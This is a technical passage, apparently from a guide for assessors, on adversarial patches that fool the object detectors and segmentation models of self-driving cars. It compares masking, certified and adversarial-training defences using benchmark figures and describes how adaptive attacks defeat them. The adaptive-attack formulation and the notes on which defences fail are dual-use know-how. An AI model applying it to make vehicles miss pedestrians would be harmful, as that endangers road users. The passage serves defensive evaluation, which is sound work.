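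| Time to recovery | Time from the first correct detection after the attack until the car responds correctly |

The stopping margin shows damage that a yes-or-no result misses, much as delays do in robot tasks. If a patch makes a car stop 20 centimetres before the line instead of its usual 3 metres, the car has committed no violation, but on a wet road it could. For moving objects, the smallest time to collision serves the same purpose. Time to collision is the gap divided by the closing speed, so a gap of 20 metres closing at 10 m/s gives two seconds.

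*Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) shows that a temporary detection failure can cause a collision even after detection recovers. The attacks targeted LiDAR rather than a camera, but they also made the car ahead disappear temporarily. On a simulated highway, detection gaps of more than 0.4 seconds led to collisions in 27.3% of runs. The collisions happened after the car ahead reappeared, because the controller treated it as a new object. Braking began 0.6 seconds late on average, and the minimum time to collision fell from 1.9 to 0.7 seconds. In stop-and-go traffic, collisions were rarer, but the car came within a metre of the one ahead in 34.6% of runs, compared with 2.3% normally.

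A delay of this size is serious at town speeds. The car in the earlier example needs 21 metres to stop from 50 km/h. If it starts braking 0.6 seconds late, it hits the pedestrian at about 39 km/h. A report that only counts collisions would treat this impact the same as one at walking pace.

System-level success rates also need a control patch for comparison. *Off the Rails* (2026) tested patches on planners that compute a driving path directly from sensor data. On one recorded drive, a patch with a random texture had an attack success rate of 100% against one planner, but the collision rate didn't change. The optimised patch raised the collision rates of two other planners from 16.7% to 33.3%. Over a larger set of drives, it raised the share of cases with an unsafe time to collision from 4.9% to 22.8% for the planner DiffusionDrive.

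When an attack makes the model detect an object that isn't there, the hazard is often unnecessary braking rather than a missed object. The assessor should record how often the car brakes without cause, how hard it brakes and how long it stays stopped, because a sudden stop can cause a rear-end collision even if the car never hits anything.

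## Choosing and testing defences

The right defence depends on how the patch does its damage. A patch that affects only nearby pixels calls for a different response from one that changes labels across the whole image. Earlier measurements can therefore narrow the choice:

| Finding | Response to try first | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Damage stays near the patch | Find the patch and mask it | The software masks people or misses unfamiliar patches |
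| Damage spreads far from the patch | Change the architecture or the training | Accuracy on clean images may fall |
| The model also fails with the control patch | Train it on partly covered objects | The optimised pattern may still work |
| The attacked fused system does worse than LiDAR alone | Gate the camera or cross-check the sensors | Ordinary disagreements cause false alarms |
| Misses come in short runs | Let the tracker bridge them | False objects last longer too |

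### Matching the defence to the failure

A masking defence covers suspected patch pixels with a plain colour before the image reaches the model. Even a perfect mask leaves part of the person hidden behind a plain rectangle, so the failure rate with a plain control patch is roughly the lowest that masking can achieve. If a detector misses 20% of people partly covered by a grey card, it first needs to get better at detecting covered objects. Liu and colleagues suggest fine-tuning detectors on images with randomly placed black blocks.

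Masking also stops damage far from the patch if the software finds the patch. Changing the model's architecture can help even when the software misses it. In *Towards Robust Semantic Segmentation against Patch-based Attack via Attention Refinement*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2024) attribute much of the distant damage to attention, which lets each position in an image draw information from other positions. They put a patch of 150 by 150 pixels in a corner and measured how closely the output matched a label map chosen by the attacker. The match was 5.9% mIoU for a network without attention, 29.3% for one with local attention and 74.6% for one with attention across the whole image.

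One defence caps the attention weight that any position can give to a single other position at 30%, and randomly drops half of the attention weights. On a SegFormer network, it reduced the match with the attacker's labels from 49.3% to 33.7%, while accuracy on clean images stayed at 48.3% mIoU. The cap alone reduced the match to 34.1%, so it accounts for nearly all of the improvement.

A likely reason for the remaining damage is that a patch covers many positions. Suppose a network divides an image into 32 by 32 positions and the patch covers 81 of them. If those 81 receive the highest weight the cap allows and all others receive the lowest, the patch still supplies about 97% of the information at the affected position.

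In a fused system, gating means reducing a sensor's influence when its data seem unreliable. In the made-up fusion example, a gate that set the patched camera feature to 0 would raise the pedestrian's score from 0.08 to 0.38, above the threshold of 0.3. But the gate needs a reliable sign that something is wrong, and an attacker may be able to design a patch that does not trigger the gate.

One possible sign is a conflict between sensors. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025), a study of mirrors that create false LiDAR objects, proposes a monitor that flags such conflicts. It also warns against discarding every object that only one sensor detects, because a camera can miss a real obstacle in the dark. Against patches that hide objects from the camera, a safer rule would be to keep any object that only LiDAR detects and slow the car down. A radar cross-check needs the raw radar points, because camera-radar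 detectors like those Zhou and colleagues describe may discard points that match no camera proposal.

Tracking can bridge short gaps in detection. If the tracker drops a pedestrian at the sixth missed frame, and the patch never causes more than eight misses in a row, raising the limit to ten would keep the track. At ten frames per second, though, the tracker would also keep a false pedestrian for up to a second after the last false detection, and could carry the error from a displaced box through more frames. A higher limit helps little against a patch that prevents detection continuously for several seconds.

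### Nine masking defences compared

Zheng and colleagues compared 11 published defences for detectors in a benchmark presented at the computer vision conference ICCV in 2025. They used 13 attack methods and 11 detectors to make 94 patches, and applied each patch to 1,000 photographs, giving 94,000 images. For hiding attacks, they put the patch on every labelled person.

Nine of the defences try to find and remove the patch, but offer no guarantee. They look for different signs:

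- **SAC** uses a small segmentation network to mark patch pixels, then completes the marked area to a likely patch shape.
- **PAD** uses the Segment Anything Model to find regions that don't fit their surroundings.
- **Adyolo** adds "patch" to the classes of a YOLO detector.
- **NAPGuard** is a detector trained to find patches, including natural-looking ones.
- **LGS** looks for abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels.
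- **Zmask** looks for unusually strong activity inside the network.
- **Jedi** looks for areas of high entropy, which contain unusually dense and irregular detail.
- **DIFFender** uses a diffusion model, a kind of image generator, to locate the patch and redraw the area.
- **NutNet** is a network trained to reconstruct only ordinary images, so it reconstructs patches badly and the error reveals them.

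The next table shows the AP for persons in per cent. The attackers optimised these patches against the undefended detectors.

| Defence | Clean images | Attacked, mean | Attacked, lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.70 | 30.74 | – |
| NutNet | 89.41 | 76.53 | 55.79 |
| PAD | 91.41 | 76.12 | 40.99 |
| NAPGuard | 92.68 | 75.94 | 46.93 |
| LGS | 86.64 | 71.58 | 29.55 |
| Adyolo | 92.69 | 63.12 | 26.59 |
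| SAC | 92.70 | 60.88 | 20.62 |
| Jedi | 87.86 | 58.85 | 18.96 |
| Zmask | 90.99 | 56.71 | 6.43 |
| DIFFender | 86.55 | 56.23 | 11.98 |

The three best defences are within 0.6 points of each other on average. NutNet's advantage is its worst case, which is almost 15 points better than PAD's. But the last column evidently leaves out some of the benchmark's own patches. SAC's lowest value there is 20.62%, yet its AP against the AdvCloak patch was 4.17% in another test. NutNet scored 64.14% against the same patch.

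The averages also hide large differences between detectors. On YOLOv7, NutNet lowered the clean AP from 95.6% to 87.2% and the mean AP under patch attack from 65.1% to 63.7%. An assessor therefore has to test a defence with the detector that the system will use.

A defence's accuracy in locating patches was a poor guide to how well it protected the detector. NAPGuard's masks matched the true patches best, but NutNet had the lowest attack success rate, although its masks were only average in accuracy. A mask that misses the patch's edges may still disable the patch, while one that spills onto the person can itself make the detector miss them. The defences also located large patches more accurately than small ones, but detectors found fewer people after large patches were masked, probably because larger masks cover more of the body. An assessor should score the detector's results after masking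 as well as the mask's accuracy.

Some defences are too slow for driving. PAD takes about 30 seconds per image, during which a car at 50 km/h travels more than 400 metres. SAC was the fastest of the nine defences, and NutNet was also among the fastest.

Results for hiding attacks don't necessarily carry over to creating attacks. Zheng and colleagues tested patches that make YOLOv2 report a false person. PAD and NutNet reduced the AP of these false detections to zero on all six detectors, but DIFFender made the attack more effective on SSD, raising the AP from 3.0% to 12.6%.

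### Printed, natural-looking and unfamiliar patches

The benchmark includes a test of 30 printed patches at 3, 6 and 9 metres, in five levels of light and from many angles. The defences did worst when the camera was within 30 degrees of directly facing the patch, where AP was 30% to 50% lower than at other angles. PAD did worse than many other defences in this test because it often mistook people for patches and masked them. The test has only 540 frames, or 18 per patch, so it is more reliable for broad comparisons than for small differences.

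Some patches look like ordinary pictures, such as a dog on a T-shirt. Most defences barely improved detection against these, which could suggest that natural-looking patches are the most dangerous. Here are the AP values for SAC and NutNet against such a patch (GNAP) and a conspicuous one (T-SEA):

| Patch | No defence | SAC | NutNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| GNAP, natural-looking | 73.5% | 73.5% | 80.5% |
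| T-SEA, conspicuous | 36.6% | 48.8% | 68.0% |

SAC does not improve detection against GNAP patches, but the detector still finds far more people under GNAP than under T-SEA. A report that gives only the improvement from a defence would wrongly make GNAP look like the stronger attack.

Researchers had attributed defences' trouble with natural-looking patches to the patches' lack of fine, high-contrast detail. Zheng and colleagues found little difference in such detail between natural-looking patches and other patches. They suggest instead that defences fail on patches unlike those they were trained on.

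To test this, they retrained SAC, Adyolo and NAPGuard on their own, more varied collection. The AP rose by 15.09 points on average across seven kinds of patch. Two of the seven, AdvCloak and AdvTshirt, were absent from the new training data:

| Defence | AdvCloak, before | AdvCloak, after | AdvTshirt, before | AdvTshirt, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 4.2% | 71.3% | 34.3% | 64.5% |
| Adyolo | 18.3% | 22.4% | 8.2% | 37.5% |
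| NAPGuard | 52.2% | 73.2% | 50.2% | 70.9% |

On average, the defences gained more on these two unseen patches (28.7 points) than on the five in the training collection (9.6 points), mainly because their initial scores on the unseen patches were so low. Their final scores were still lower on the unseen patches, averaging 57% compared with 78% on the other five. Adyolo gained only four points on AdvCloak and would still miss most people wearing it.

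More training data doesn't always improve a defence. When Zheng and colleagues retrained Adyolo and NAPGuard on the APRICOT photographs, AP fell in three of four tests on unseen patches. An assessor should keep some attack methods entirely out of the training data and test on those, because testing on new photographs of familiar patches doesn't show how the defence handles unfamiliar ones.

### Attacks that take the defence into account

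An adaptive attack optimises the patch against the detector and the defence together. For a masking defence, the attacker can minimise

$$L = L_{obj} + \lambda L_{find}$$

where $L_{obj}$ is the detector's highest remaining score for the person, $L_{find}$ measures how strongly the defence marks the patch, and $\lambda$ sets the balance. The result is a pattern that the defence doesn't recognise as a patch but that still hides the person.

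Such attacks have a long record of success. Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches*, showed that simple white-box attacks easily broke most existing defences that clean the image first. Liu and colleagues measured the effect for detectors when they introduced SAC. This table shows the mAP of Faster R-CNN with a 100 by 100 pixel patch on COCO photographs, compared with 49.0% on clean images without a defence:

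| Defence | Ordinary attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.4% | 14.4% |
| JPEG compression | 37.2% | 18.0% |
| Smoothing | 38.1% | 17.5% |
| LGS | 35.2% | 15.9% |
| SAC | 45.0% | 44.0% |

LGS improved the score by 20.8 points under the ordinary attack but by only 1.5 under the adaptive one. SAC scored almost as well under the adaptive attack as under the ordinary one, largely because Liu and colleagues had trained its patch finder on patches designed to fool it. Without this training and the shape-completion step, SAC scored 18.7% under the adaptive attack.

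The benchmark reached the opposite conclusion about SAC, listing it among the defences that adaptive attacks easily bypass. Zheng and colleagues say they reused Liu and colleagues' adaptive attack, but the patch placement differed. Liu and colleagues put one patch at a random position in each image, while the benchmark put one on every person. Whatever the cause of the disagreement, a defence's success against one adaptive attack in one setting is weak evidence that it will work in another.

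PAD stayed largely robust in the benchmark, and DIFFender was less susceptible than NutNet. Zheng and colleagues conclude that complex or random defences are relatively robust, as are those that look for properties common to all effective patches. Zmask and Jedi, which are in the last group, look for strong network activity or dense detail, and an attacker who reduces these also tends to weaken the patch.

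The conclusion about complex and random defences is open to question because gradient masking may have caused the attacks to fail. Zheng and colleagues could not trace gradients through PAD, so they constrained the patch to resemble its surroundings. This may have hidden some of the signs PAD uses to detect patches, but they didn't optimise the patch directly against PAD. PAD may therefore have done well because it is robust or because the attack was weak.

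An assessor can distinguish the two with a stronger attack:

- **For PAD**, train a substitute network to imitate its masks, compute gradients through the substitute, and score the finished patch on PAD itself.
- **For a random defence such as DIFFender**, average the gradient over many random runs at each step. With 20 independent runs, the random error falls to less than a quarter of its size in a single run.
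- **For both**, also try a gradient-free search and patches that have already beaten other defences.

If any of these attacks does clearly better than the original one, the original result overstated the defence's robustness. If they all pass the usual attack-strength checks but still fail against the defence, the evidence that it is robust is much stronger.

These checks take a long time when the defence is slow. At 30 seconds per image, 1,000 optimisation steps against PAD take more than eight hours, even with one image per step. This delay hinders testers more than attackers, who can optimise a patch in advance and reuse it. Randomness can also help an attacker on the road. If a randomised defence fails to mask the patch in some frames, the assessor has to check whether those failures come in long runs.

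### What a certificate guarantees

A certified defence comes with a mathematical proof that patches within stated limits on number and size cannot cause a particular failure. The proof covers adaptive attacks, so nobody has to find the strongest patch. But it applies only to the objects or pixels that pass the certification test.

*ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) certifies detectors against hiding attacks. It draws evenly spaced vertical and horizontal lines across the image and runs the detector separately on the two parts either side of each line. If a patch doesn't touch a line, it lies entirely in one part, so the other part is free of it. *ObjectSeeker* then adds the boxes found in the parts to those from the full image and removes duplicates in a way that preserves the guarantee.

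The certificate promises that at least one box with the right class will cover a stated part of the object. The required overlap is

$$\text{IoA} = \frac{|b_{\text{true}} \cap b_{\text{found}}|}{|b_{\text{true}}|} > T$$

where $b_{\text{true}}$ is the object's true box, $b_{\text{found}}$ is the reported one and $T$ is a threshold. Unlike the usual IoU criterion, this condition can accept a box around only a pedestrian's legs. The certificate doesn't cover creating attacks.

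The main guarantee also assumes a single patch. If equally tall posters stand to the left and right of a pedestrian, every half that shows her whole body also contains at least part of a poster.

Certified recall is the share of real objects for which the guarantee holds. An earlier method, DetectorGuard, certified about 30% of objects in the VOC photographs and 10% in COCO, for one patch that covers 1% of the image and lies far from the object. ObjectSeeker improved certified recall by roughly 10 to 40 points across its tests and lost about 1% in clean performance. It also requires more computation. With 30 vertical and 30 horizontal lines, the detector has to process 120 half-images in addition to the original.

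*Certified Defences Against Adversarial Patch Attacks on Semantic Segmentation* (Yatsura, Sakmann and colleagues, 2022) presents two defences, each with a different kind of guarantee. Both hide parts of the image, fill the gaps with an image-completion network and segment each completed version. They work with any existing segmentation model.

The stronger guarantee, called recovery, is that a pixel keeps its label under attack. In one arrangement, the software makes five versions of the image, each showing a different set of narrow columns. A patch no wider than a column can touch at most two neighbouring columns, so it can affect at most two versions. If all five versions yield the same label for a pixel in the clean image, at least three will still yield it under attack, and the majority vote will preserve that label.

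Under the weaker guarantee, called detection, a certified pixel either keeps its label or triggers an alert. The hidden areas overlap so that at least one version of the image hides the whole patch, wherever it is. The software then compares each pixel's label in the original image with its labels in all the versions.

| Guarantee | Patch size | Pixels certified | Cost on clean images |
|---|---|---|---|
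| Recovery | 0.5% of the image | 46% | The vote replaces the model's output and may be less accurate |
| Detection | 1% of the image | 63% | The output stays the same, but some pixels raise false alerts |

These results are for the segmentation model BEiT-B on ADE20K, a collection of varied everyday scenes. In detection mode, false alerts could affect up to 37% of pixels, because any disagreement between versions triggers an alert. Certification on five graphics processors took about 2.2 seconds per image for recovery and 3.6 seconds for detection.

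Coverage of pedestrians may also be poor even when the overall percentage is high. On a 512 by 512 pixel image, a square patch covering 0.5% is about 36 pixels wide. With columns of that width, a person 30 pixels wide is visible in at most two of the five versions. If the image-completion network replaces the person with road in the other three, the vote labels the person as road even without an attack. An assessor should therefore ask for the certified percentage for each class.

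The patch limits are small for a road scene as well. With the camera from the earlier examples, a billboard of 3 by 2 metres covers more than 1% of the frame once the car is within about 34 metres. The detection certificate in the table would then stop applying before the car reaches 21 metres, where it needs to start braking. Certifying against larger patches would solve this, but normally leaves fewer pixels certified.

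A certified figure is a lower limit on a defence's performance against all the attacks the certificate covers, while a measured figure describes only the attacks tested. Zheng and colleagues tested ObjectSeeker with one T-SEA patch and measured an AP of 69.2% on YOLOv3, compared with 87.4% for NutNet. Although ObjectSeeker is a certified defence, its 69.2% is only a measured score, because it comes from one kind of attack. NutNet is the better choice against that attack, but its 87.4% sets no lower limit on how well it would do against another. An assessor should report both certified and measured figures for a certified defence, with certified recall and measured AP in separate columns.

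### Training the detector on attacked images

Adversarial training changes the detector itself instead of filtering its input. *PBCAT* (Li, Zhu and colleagues), also presented at ICCV, combined two kinds of attack during training. Each object had a 50% chance of receiving a patch at a random place inside its bounding box. The method divided each patch into 64 squares and kept the half where changes most affected the detector's loss. It also added faint noise to the whole image, changing pixel values by at most 4 on a 0 to 255 scale.

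The tests used a patch on the body (AdvPatch) and two patterns that cover a person's clothes (AdvTexture and AdvCaT). Li and colleagues used adaptive white-box attacks for every defence. The table shows the AP for persons in per cent, with Faster R-CNN as the detector:

| Defence | AdvPatch | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| NAPGuard | 47.0 | 2.2 | 0.4 |
| SAC | 57.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
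| Jedi | 64.4 | 2.3 | 0.7 |
| Training on faint noise (AdvOD) | 56.1 | 30.5 | 39.6 |
| PBCAT | 77.6 | 60.2 | 56.4 |

Masking offered almost no protection against adversarial clothing, perhaps partly because a mask over the whole outfit would also remove most of the person. PBCAT did much better, though Faster R-CNN still had an AP of 92.5% on clean images in the same synthetic scenes. On clean photographs from the INRIA pedestrian collection, AP was 95.4% with PBCAT and 96.2% without it.

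The faint noise was essential. Training with patches alone gave an AP of 35.4% against AdvPatch, slightly worse than no defence. Adding noise raised it to 72.8%, and choosing the most sensitive squares raised it further to 77.6%. Larger training patches didn't always help, perhaps because they destroyed too much of the object for the detector to learn from.

The benefit also varied between detectors. Against AdvPatch, PBCAT raised the AP of DN-DETR, a transformer-based detector, from 2.4% to 56.3%, but raised FCOS's AP only from 53.9% to 58.0%. Li and colleagues didn't test YOLO models. They also didn't compare PBCAT with PAD, NutNet or DIFFender, so their results don't show whether it would beat the strongest masking defences in the benchmark.

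Gradient masking is a less likely explanation for PBCAT's success, because the attack could optimise directly against the trained detector. There is less evidence from physical tests. Li and colleagues tested the trained detector on four videos of people in adversarial clothing and report that it detected the people in most frames, but they don't give a rate. They argue that digital results are sufficient because printing weakens attacks. Printing does usually weaken a fixed patch, but it can also change which attack works best, as Woo and Lee found for vehicles seen from above.

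### Measurements for any defence

Whatever the defence, an assessor needs the same set of measurements with and without it:

| Measurement | What to report |
|---|---|
| Clean performance | Accuracy for each important class, on the deployed detector |
| Worst attack | The most damaging patch in the scope, as well as the average |
| Adaptive attack | The result of optimising against the complete defended system |
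| Delay | Typical and longest processing time on the system's own computer |
| False alarms | How often the defence masks, warns or brakes without a patch, per hour |
| System test | Violations, collisions and stopping margins on repeated approaches |

Most journeys involve no patch, so a small loss on clean images can outweigh a large gain on attacked ones. The benchmark's averages give a rough break-even point for each defence. NutNet loses 3.3 AP points on clean images and gains 45.8 on attacked ones, so it raises average AP only if more than about 7% of images contain a patch. NAPGuard loses 0.02 points and gains 45.2, so it breaks even at about 0.04%. This doesn't make NAPGuard the better defence, since its worst-case result is lower. But a defence that runs all the time should lose very little AP on clean images unless there is a good reason to accept a larger loss.

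A defence that delays detection lengthens the stopping distance. If it adds half a second before the detector reports a pedestrian, a car at 50 km/h travels another 7 metres before it brakes, and its stopping distance grows from 21 metres to 28. The defence then has to defeat the patch from farther away, where the pedestrian is smaller and harder to detect. If the defence can't keep up with the camera and skips frames, the tracker also receives fewer detections.

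A false-alarm rate that looks small per frame can be intolerable on the road. At ten frames per second, false alarms in 0.1% of frames amount to 36 an hour. Requiring several alarms in a row would reduce this number but delay the response to a real patch. Test drives should include posters, patterned clothes and road signs, the harmless objects that a patch finder is most likely to mask.

The assessor has to repeat the system test because a defence can improve the detector without making the car any safer. For example, a defence might halve the number of missed frames but recover only those within 10 metres, so a car at 50 km/h would still start braking too late. The repeated approaches should use the original patch, a new patch optimised against the defended system and a control patch, with the defence running at its normal speed on the car's own computer.
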